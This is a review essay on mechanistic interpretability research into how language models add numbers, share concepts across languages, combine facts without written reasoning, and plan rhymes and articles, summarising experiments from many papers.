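In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) proposed that models work on the units, tens and hundreds separately, even when each number is a single token. They looked for MLP neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column, such as neurons that had similar activity whenever the units were 7 + 1. They then swapped the activity of those neurons between two addition problems.

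If the neurons for the units control only the last digit, copying their activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the second answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed as intended in 51 per cent of swaps for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the range was 15 to 33.5 per cent. Failed swaps rarely changed a different digit instead. The neurons are therefore fairly specific to their columns, but the swaps should have worked far more often if the model added purely by column.

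Ameisen and colleagues found a different division of labour when they made an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. A second path dealt with the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums, and from there to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method needs no explicit carry, because the rough estimate already includes it. (When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1.)

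Carrying can help distinguish these accounts. Baeumel and colleagues avoided carries in their main experiments, but also copied the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into 347 + 231. In the school method, carrying a 1 to the tens would now change the answer from 578 to 582. The rough-size method should also give 582, since that is the number nearest to 578 that ends in 2. But the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582.

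In Llama 3 8B, the neurons for the units don't seem to pass on the carry, and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that a separate mechanism handles it. This counts against the school method in this model, and somewhat against the rough-size method. But the neurons for rough size might respond to blocks of ten, such as 570 to 579, which would also favour 572.

*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that networks learn the school method by themselves. It reports that small transformers trained on addition learned the leading digits of a sum before the units, the reverse of the human order. The pattern persisted in networks ten times larger and in Pythia-1B, which had already been trained on ordinary text. Someone who adds by columns can't be sure of the leading digits before finishing the units.

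### One mechanism or several?

Several of these seemingly competing accounts may describe the same neurons. Arora and colleagues looked in Llama 3.1 8B for the kinds of addition features that Ameisen and colleagues had found in Claude, such as features for the last digit of the answer, and found them in single neurons. Nikankin and colleagues had already found the same features in single neurons of other models.

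*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest link between the rules and the helix. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does this even though earlier work had shown that it represents the months in a circle, so it could have moved six places round that circle instead. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activity from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model never answered with a month, and in over 60 per cent of cases it gave either the predicted number or a number exactly 100 higher.

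Much of this addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, or 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons. Ablating them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while ablating all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The model also uses most of them for months, weekdays and hours.

A single neuron in one of these groups looks like a rule of thumb. In questions about the time, one neuron with period 5 multiplies a signal that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 by one that responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5. But each neuron also adds to the stream an arrow that points in a fixed direction on a dial, and the arrows from a group sum to one that points to the answer on that dial. For four hours after 18:00, the dials with periods 5,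 10 and 20 all point to 2 and the dial with period 2 points to "even", which is correct for 22.

The dials with short periods help separate neighbouring numbers, as the higher frequencies did in the network for sums modulo 113. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons for odd and even, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

So a remainder rule can be one neuron's contribution to a dial. Range rules could also come from the slow dials and the steadily growing part of the helix. Baeumel and colleagues suggest something similar for their digit circuits. In a small, informal check, they found a neuron for even answers in the units circuit and one for answers between 900 and 999 in the hundreds circuit.

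Some of the disagreement remains.

- Nikankin and colleagues describe the rules as unrelated, while the neurons in Feucht and colleagues' groups work together in an organised way.
- The circuits differ enormously in size. Baeumel and colleagues assigned about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in a typical layer to one of the digit circuits. This is partly because they selected neurons by how well their activity distinguished the digits, rather than by how much the answer depended on each one.
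- Ameisen and colleagues found features that waves don't describe well, such as one for numbers that start with 95.
- Feucht and colleagues studied a single model, and they suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, because most of the remaining errors involved two large numbers.

When Llama 3.1 8B adds small numbers, "bag of heuristics" is a reasonable description of single neurons but not of how they combine. The groups of neurons encode the sum in a common format that the model uses for several tasks, which fits the algorithmic description. The model's method isn't the algorithm taught in school, and this evidence doesn't show that it extends to numbers of any length.

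### The same sum in symbols, words and code

An algorithm for adding should work whether the problem is "26 + 47", a story about apples or a line of Python. Ameisen and colleagues saw some evidence of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the volume number plus 1959 gives the year, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

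Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters use the same neurons for arithmetic in different formats. They wrote the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code, ranked the MLP neurons separately for each format, and selected the neurons that ranked high in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as they included lower-ranked ones, so the formats seem to share a core set of neurons and differ more in the rest.

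In Llama 3 8B, the researchers drew the shared neurons from the top 100 to 500 per layer and ablated all the other neurons in the later layers. The model still added and subtracted almost as well as it did intact. Removing only the shared neurons hurt performance a lot, while removing random neurons hurt it very little. The experiment left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so it shows that the formats share the last stage of the calculation, but not whether they also share the work of reading the problem.

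The set of neurons changed less across the three formats than the roles those neurons played. Only 53.9 per cent of the shared addition neurons fitted exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6 per cent. Most of the others fitted overlapping sets of types.

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication, while copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit when it succeeds and when it fails, and that the failures come from the circuit's state.

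That may be right, but the successful run had already begun to compute the answer in those neurons, so copying their activity could give the failed run the answer regardless of what had gone wrong there. The experiment does show that the final layers can use the same activity in either format.

### Sums unlike the training data

The two descriptions lead to the most clearly different predictions for sums that are not in a model's training text. If a model runs a general procedure, it should do about as well on a pair of numbers that never occurs in that text as on a common pair of similar size. If it relies on separately learned rules, its mistakes should cluster where the rules are weak or missing. The best test would use a model with public training text, so that researchers could check which sums it had seen. They would then check whether the same neurons are active for seen and unseen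 sums.

Most tests make the numbers longer. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested Gemma-2-2b on adding numbers of up to nine digits, and reports that the model had not learned one general rule for all the lengths.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), by three of the researchers who proposed the digit circuits, found that models use a shortcut when they add, looking only one column ahead for a carry. A model that writes its answer one digit at a time has to choose the leading digit before it has written the digits to the right. For 147 + 255 = 402, it should start with 4. But the tens digits add up to 9, which doesn't produce a carry by itself, so the model writes 3. It misses the carry from the units, which turns the 9 into a 10.

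This is how a rule of thumb should behave. In 10 per cent of random sums the tens digits add up to exactly 9, and the units produce a carry in 45 per cent of those, so a model that ignored the units would get the first digit wrong in only 4.5 per cent of cases. Someone testing it on random sums might think it had learned to carry. The paper also reports that the shortcut becomes less reliable when the model adds more than two numbers.

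More capable models still had trouble with borderline carries. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of them did poorly as the numbers grew longer. Some mistakes came from lining up the columns wrongly, and others from carrying when a column came to 9 or failing to carry when it came to 10. Together, these two kinds of error accounted for 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's mistakes and about 90 per cent of Claude's and Gemini's.

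The carrying errors looked like independent slips. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability $p$, it gets a sum with $n$ of them right with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With a 1 per cent chance of a slip on each borderline carry, the chance of getting 100 of them right is about 37 per cent. A person who understood column addition perfectly but was slightly careless would also become less accurate as the numbers got longer, so this decline alone isn't evidence against an algorithm. It is more informative that the slips happen when a column sums to 9 or 10. This suggests that the models estimate whether a column will carry, and that the estimate is least reliable near the boundary. The alignment errors may have little to do with adding, since some models split long numbers into chunks of several digits and then have to match up the chunks.

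Changing the notation is another way to make a sum unfamiliar. *Semantic Deception* (2025) gave models a dictionary of invented symbols for the digits and operators, then a sum written in those symbols. It reused the same five sums with different dictionaries, so only the notation changed. A model with a general method for adding would only have to translate the symbols first. But a wrong answer could come from the translation, so researchers would need to check inside the model whether its addition neurons had received the right numbers.

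### Giant lookup tables of shallow circuits

Some people generalize from cases like these. In early 2026, one contributor to the forum LessWrong described language models as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits. On this view, a model contains an enormous number of short computations, each limited by the number of layers, and a simple process selects the ones that suit the input. The contributor saw support for this in models' attempts at hard problems, where they often seemed to try one strategy after another and seldom seemed to use the details of a failure to work out a new one.

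*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes a related theory of behaviour, without relying on circuits, in which a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. A task's rarity should therefore predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's, and models should do relatively badly at games such as chess when the rules are slightly changed. The theory is hard to test until someone specifies what counts as similar, because a sum that a model has never seen is very similar to the sums it has seen if the model has learned to add with dials. *Against LLM reductionism* objects to the word "just" in claims that models are just lookup tables, because it suggests without argument that they learn by rote and can't generalise.

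The circuits described here are certainly shallow, but a shallow circuit can still be general. In the discussion on LessWrong, one critic asked how the lookup-table view could explain the helix. Another participant pointed out that the circuit for modular addition fits in a one-layer network but is completely general within its range.

Other replies pointed out that shallow circuits can work in sequence. The school method for adding applies a small lookup table in a loop. The table needs only 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry, and applying it column by column can add numbers of any length. A language model can do the same by writing out its working, with one or a few forward passes for each column and the carries recorded in the text. Circuits can also work in sequence within one forward pass, as when Llama adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 to February.

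The contributor's main answer was that each token carries only about ten bits of information, so little of one pass's work reaches the next. But attention heads can also read the internal activity at earlier positions, which holds far more information than the tokens do. They can read only what earlier layers produced, so each further step of a computation has to happen in a later layer, until the layers run out. To continue beyond that, the model has to write its intermediate results into the text. The contributor conceded that long written reasoning allows far more sequential computation than a single pass, and had not worked out how much of the lookup-table view would still hold.

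Small errors can accumulate when circuits are chained, as they do with borderline carries. The link between two circuits can also fail even when both circuits work. Llama 3.1 8B often gets questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?" wrong, but Feucht and colleagues found that it had computed the correct sum, 30 in this example, in 63 per cent of their interventions. It had then failed to turn that sum into a month.

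## Do models answer by way of concepts and intermediate steps?

Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by first computing 14, a number that appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the cognitive description is right, models should take unwritten steps like this with meanings as well as numbers, and they should use concepts that stay the same when the wording changes.

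### Opposites in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and made an attribution graph for each prompt. The three graphs were very similar, although the model could in principle have used an unrelated set of word associations for each language.

In the circuit for each of the three prompts, early features at the word *small*, *petit* or *小* represent the word's connection with size. Antonym features in the middle layers, at the last position, then lead to features for largeness. A separate group of features tracks the language, using cues such as the opening quotation mark, and steers the output towards a word in that language. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 had enough influence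 to appear in all three simplified graphs, so the circuits overlap a lot but are not identical.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed one part at a time.

- They replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- They replaced the features for size with features for temperature, taken from an English prompt about "hot". The model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
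- They replaced the early features that detect the language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

A self-contained French circuit would have little use for features from an English prompt, so this is strong evidence that the model uses the same concepts in all three languages. But the synonym features had to be six times as active as in their original prompt, which is far outside the model's normal range. There is also a gap in the middle of the circuit, because the antonym features seem to act mainly by changing where attention heads attend, and attribution graphs of this kind can't show that.

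To measure how common shared features are, the researchers compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes the same three phases in Llama 3.2 1B, for translation and for an unfinished sentence about the best dish.

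*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes the early layers of that model differently. Its language-specific features lie mostly in the middle to late layers, while the features shared by nine or more languages lie mostly in the early to middle ones. In both papers, the model ends in language-specific layers. Their results for the early layers may differ because one traced the features that influenced an answer and the other sorted features by the languages that activate them.

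English also has a special status in these models. In Haiku, the shared features for largeness have stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones. Gurnee and colleagues later used their J-lens, which picks out words a model is poised to output, on a newer Claude model answering the same question in Chinese. The English words *big* and *bigger* appeared in the middle layers, and swapping them for *long* and *longer* changed the Chinese answer from 大 (big) to 长 (long). Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English". However, the J-lens labels every direction with a token, so a language-neutral concept with an especially strong link to English would probably also show up as *big*.

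A concept should also be useful for more than one task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and made the same swap in each, replacing the concept of France with that of China. The answers changed to China's. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens, so the failures may partly reflect the limits of the tool.

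The model uses these concepts for only some tasks. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave it a Spanish passage and swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Writing Spanish and answering questions about Spanish therefore seem to depend on different internal information.

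### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes *Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is* with *Austin*. It could do this in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving the capital of Texas. Alternatively, it could have learned that *Austin* tends to follow text containing *Dallas* and *capital*.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model reaches *Austin* both through an intermediate step and by a shortcut. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, although the prompt doesn't contain the word *Texas*. The word *capital* activates features that promote the names of capitals in general. Together with the Texas features, these activate features for saying *Austin*. The features for Dallas also promote *Austin* directly.

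Suppressing the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. So the two halves of the question have partly separate effects, as the graph implies.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers ran the same prompt with *Oakland* in place of *Dallas* and identified the features for California. When they then suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered *Sacramento*. The prompt still contained *Dallas*, so the later part of the circuit must use whichever state the intermediate features represent. The swap also worked with other places, but the features for places that aren't US states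 sometimes had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a circuit for states.

### A medical diagnosis

In a more complicated example, several pieces of evidence lead to one unstated conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues told Haiku about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They had it name one other symptom to ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

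The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but features for it were active. Pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. The preeclampsia features activated features for further symptoms of the condition, including the two likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a reasonable alternative diagnosis, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

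The diagnosis is therefore an intermediate step, like Texas in the Dallas example. But this is a textbook case with an obvious leading diagnosis, and the researchers say the model also seems to use many heuristics in parallel, some less medically sound.

Another of their examples is harder to interpret. A man has fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model asks about chest pain. This is a useful question because chest pain would help distinguish a heart attack or similar emergency from heart failure. Features for both conditions were active, but the man's symptoms gave only weak support to the emergency features. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses or simply associating chest pain with heart trouble.

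They also report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. These examples show that Haiku can use intermediate steps, but not how often it does.

### Combining two facts across many prompts

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested models on large sets of prompts that require two facts, such as *The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is*. The first step is to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, and the second is to recall his mother. The researchers checked whether mentioning the song made the model recall Wonder internally, and then whether strengthening that recall helped the model use stored facts about him. For some types of prompt, both happened in more than 80 per cent of cases. On average,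 though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, offered an explanation for the weak second step. They assembled 82,020 two-step questions and tried to remove those that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped *The spouse of the performer of Imagine is* if the model also answered *Yoko Ono* to *The spouse of Imagine is* or to *The spouse of the performer is*. They then looked for the intermediate answer, John Lennon, by copying the model's activity at *Imagine* into a second prompt that made the model describe what the activity represented.

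In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate answer first became readable at around layer 9 on questions the model got right. The final answer became readable at the last position at around layer 14. Between the two, attention heads carry information from *Imagine* to the end of the sentence. This order fits a two-step process. It also suggests that the process fails when the first step finishes too late for the model to recall the fact needed for the second. Each layer has its own weights, so a model that can recall John Lennon's wife in its early layers may be unable to recall her in its later ones.

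On questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong despite answering both halves correctly on their own, the intermediate answer appeared about three layers later than on questions it got right. Four of the six models showed this delay to some degree, but in the other two the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier on questions they got wrong.

Biran and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention they called back-patching. They took the activity at one position in a later layer and put it into an earlier layer at the same position, so that it passed through the layers in between again. This corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the position. They counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so these figures assume the best choice of layers, which nobody using the model would know in advance.

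*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions with more steps. The paper's counts imply that when Llama 3 8B could supply every separate fact, it correctly answered 59 per cent of two-step questions, 41 per cent of three-step questions and 41 per cent of four-step questions. For GPT-J, an older model, the figures were 44, 27 and 19 per cent respectively.

On two-step questions, the intermediate and final answers appeared in the expected order. On four-step questions, Llama's final answer became readable at the last position around layer 4 on average, before the first intermediate answer became readable at the subject of the question. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once and later attention heads select among them. The early answer can act as a kind of intuition, and its effect is larger in weaker models and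 on longer questions. Their decoding method may miss steps that are present. But if the order is right, the early answer can't have come from a completed chain of steps, and some correct answers to long questions would depend considerably on association.

### Facts that a model has never seen together

A shortcut like the one from Dallas to Austin can develop only if the training text connects the starting point to the answer. Researchers can rule out such a shortcut by teaching a model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts they had learned in extra training, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Since no training text could have contained the combined answer, these successes are evidence of two-step recall. The failures show that a model can learn two facts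 without being able to combine them.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled all of their models' training. They invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, an employer, a friend and an enemy, and trained small GPT-2 models on their biographies. The models correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts, but only about 1 per cent of questions that required combining facts, such as when a person's friend was born. Models up to six times larger did no better.

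The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people, in nine different formats. Accuracy on two-step questions about those people rose to as much as 76 per cent, but it stayed at 1 or 2 per cent for everyone else in every format. The 76 per cent may partly reflect memory, because the added text could already have stated some of the combined facts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. That is a fair reading of these models, but the largest had only 774 million parameters. The conclusion doesn't carry over easily to models thousands of times larger, trained on text that presents the same facts in many contexts.

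Large models have become much better at combining facts without written reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The facts are real but unlikely to occur together, and guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5 per cent of the time. Some prompts also included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler.

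| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best prompt | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because Greenblatt couldn't switch off that model's written reasoning and counted any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is also a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without the reasoning appearing in its response, which would make its scores too high. It is unclear why filler helps. Filler adds no information or layers, but it gives the model more positions at which to work in parallel.

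Two of Greenblatt's other results fit the idea that the second step comes too late. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to recall two numbers and add them, it was right 85.7 per cent of the time. It can look up both numbers at the same time, in the same layers. When it also had to name the element with that atomic number, which requires another lookup after the addition, accuracy fell to 7.3 per cent. But when the prompt supplied a table for each step and repeated the problem, it chained two or three steps perfectly, and four steps more than 75 per cent of the time. It can evidently follow a chain, so the difficulty seems to be recalling facts from its weights late in the forward pass.

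Gurnee and colleagues provide the best recent evidence about what happens inside large models when they answer correctly. They used 50 two-step prompts, such as *The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is*. The J-lens showed *spider* in the middle layers, and when they swapped it for *ant*, the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they chose the replacement at random from the same category, the answer changed as intended in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

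The swap might have worked only because the direction for *ant* already contained some of the answer "6". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, so the model was using the concept before it had computed the answer. In Opus 4.5, they also followed a chain with two intermediate results. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-lens in that order.

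Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of these 50 prompts correctly, a much higher score than any model achieved on Greenblatt's questions. The most likely reason is that the first step is easier, which leaves more layers for the second. Most models recognise "the animal that spins webs" almost as readily as the word *spider*, and Greenblatt excluded questions that begin with such familiar descriptions.

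### Does the shortcut rule out inference?

When Haiku answers *Austin*, the two-step route and the shortcut both add to the score for that word. The Sacramento experiment shows that the state features can override the shortcut when researchers set them strongly enough. It doesn't show how much each route contributed to the original answer, and the model might still have produced *Austin* with only one route.

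The route through intermediate steps is real even if the model also has a shortcut. Someone who has often read about Dallas and Austin together may think of Austin before Texas, and can still work out the answer from the map. But the shortcut makes a correct answer poor evidence of inference, even when the model knows both facts. Better evidence comes from changing the intermediate step and seeing whether the answer changes to match, or from asking questions that combine facts the training text never connected.

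By the first test, "inference" is a reasonable word for what Haiku does with Dallas and what the newer Claude models do on most of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, if it means only that the model derives one piece of information from another and uses it to reach the answer. By the second test, models' general ability looks weaker. A person who knows who someone's friend is and when that friend was born can normally combine the two facts. Karmim and colleagues' models almost never could, and even Gemini 3 Pro failed on 40 per cent of Greenblatt's two-step questions. These failures also count against describing the process as a general algorithm for looking up facts. Such an algorithm could use the same lookup at every step, but a forward pass can use a fact only in the layers that can recall it.

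## Do models plan the words they are going to write?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku used the intermediate step "Texas" to get from "Dallas" to "Austin", that step helped it produce the next word. Writing a rhyme can involve looking further ahead. Someone who has just written *He saw a carrot and had to grab it* can choose a rhyming word first and build the next line towards it, or can start the line and look for a rhyme at the end. Either method can produce a good couplet, so the finished poem doesn't show which one the writer used.

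A language model could in principle use either method. Attention heads can use information from earlier positions, so a word the model selected before starting the line could influence every forward pass until the model writes it.

### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by what an internal representation causes. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens and has a representation of some later word or concept $t$. The model is planning if the representation meets two conditions:

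- Forward planning: it causes the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k > 1$, so $t$ is not simply the next token.
- Backward planning: it causes the model to write a context that prepares for $t$.

In *The capital of Texas is Austin*, a model may already represent Austin when it reads *Texas*. If removing that representation stops it from writing *Austin* later, that is forward planning. But the model would write *is* whatever the capital was, so the example doesn't show backward planning. This definition of planning doesn't require the model to have goals or intentions.

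Many earlier studies relied on a probe to decode a later word from the model's current activity. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether such a result shows even forward planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals Llama-3-8B would choose, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (the maximum is 1). The researchers then overwrote the activity at that token, in every layer, with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Every model they tested switched to that animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and most of the time the animal didn't change.

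The experiment shows that a probe can predict a word from activity that has little influence on whether the model writes it. It doesn't prove that the last token contained nothing relevant, because the models could still have used the first sentence of the story when they reached the animal. The stories gave little sign of backward planning. For example, one introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

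A probe can also compute an answer that the model never represented. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used small rule-based worlds to look for traces of the paths that a model had not chosen. In one version, a probe that could identify the chosen path could find the target by elimination. After Sion made this impossible, the probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Sion doesn't conclude that the model ignored the other paths, since a probe can miss information that is there.

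### Rabbit and habit

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line about the carrot, and it continued *His hunger was like a starving rabbit*. In the attribution graph for *rabbit*, features for the sound of *grab it* activated features for two candidate words, *rabbit* and *habit*. These candidate-word features were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and they fed into features that promoted *rabbit* at the end. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise its rhymes.

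When the researchers suppressed the *rabbit* features at the line break, the model wrote *a powerful habit* instead. The words before the rhyme changed too. A second graph, for the word *like*, suggested that this happened because the *rabbit* features had promoted features for making comparisons. The representation of *rabbit* therefore influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

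The researchers also tried to replace the planned word with an unrelated one. They suppressed the features for *rabbit* and *habit* and activated one for *green*, at one position at a time. This changed the ending only at the line break. In 25 other poems, they injected *green* or *rabbit* at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. For example, after a first line ending in *light*, it wrote *Upon the meadow's verdant green*, which doesn't rhyme but leads naturally to *green*. In another poem, injecting *rabbit* produced a line ending in *timid hare*, so the feature seems to represent something about the animal as well as the word.

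Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some plans, or Haiku may not always plan. The 70 per cent success rate doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measures how often Haiku follows a plan that the researchers inserted. Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on it, and several groups have instead looked for the same mechanism in open models.

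### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The shortest possible plan extends one word beyond the next. After *Someone who handles financial records is*, a model should write *an* only because the word after that will be *accountant*. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. In a similar test, the models had to work out how many animals were left in order to choose between *is* and *are*.

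All five models usually wrote *a* when it was correct. The two smallest never wrote *an*. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes did, and only the largest was right in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. When the choice was between *is* and *are*, small models wrote things like *there are 1 dog*, with the right number and the wrong verb, so an inability to work out the number doesn't explain those failures.

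In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for *accountant* were already active at *is*, and they activated features that promoted *an*. Setting the planning features to zero made *an* less likely. When a model had wrongly ranked *a* above *an*, multiplying these features by five made *an* much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Those two models had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded, so part of the mechanism seems to exist before it works reliably. Neither intervention had much effect on *a*, probably because *a* is the default and the model uses the noun only to override it.

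There are two less interesting explanations for these results. First, the feature for *accountant* might raise the score of *an* directly rather than through other features. To check this, the researchers boosted the planning features again while holding all the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the original effect passes through other features. Second, the model might treat *an accountant* as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is implausible for *is 1* in a sentence about dogs. That is a good reply for the verbs, but the explanation remains possible for the articles.

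The results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, no model chose *la* in more than 60 per cent of the cases that required it, and the researchers found few planning features for the noun. Chinese has measure words that depend on the noun, somewhat like *loaf* in *a loaf of bread*. In a set of only ten Chinese sentences, replacing the features for the coming noun produced the expected new measure word in 20 to 52 per cent of cases, and larger models generally did better. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models have no single planning circuit and learn to plan piecemeal, for particular constructions.

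In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found signs of this kind of planning in much smaller models. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on questions with answers such as *an elephant* or *a whale*. They calculated the average difference in activity between questions with one answer and questions with the other, then added it to the model's activity on a new question, a method called steering. In every model, steering shifted both the noun and the article before it.

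However, the average difference includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of questions, which could include a direct signal for *a* or *an*. Hanna and Ameisen's test with the other features held fixed was designed to detect such a signal. For the smallest models, the steering result is therefore weaker evidence that the noun determines the article.

### Couplets in open models

Rhyme requires a longer plan, and the results on it conflict. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models write a second line to follow each of 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80 per cent of the time. Its circuit looked more like late retrieval than like Haiku's choice of a rhyme at the line break. The model showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that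 detect an approaching line ending caused attention heads to retrieve features for the sound at the end of the first line, which then promoted a rhyming word.

The researchers suppressed the original rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted features for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, a fairly high rate given that they normally rhyme only 60 per cent of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but not necessarily in ways that prepared for it.

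To test for preparation, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the changed line and the original line, and had the model supply a last word for each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had built the changed line around the new rhyme, it should have found that rhyme more easily there. It did about equally well with either line. The largest models did slightly better with the changed line, as planning would predict, but the researchers found no strong evidence of backward planning.

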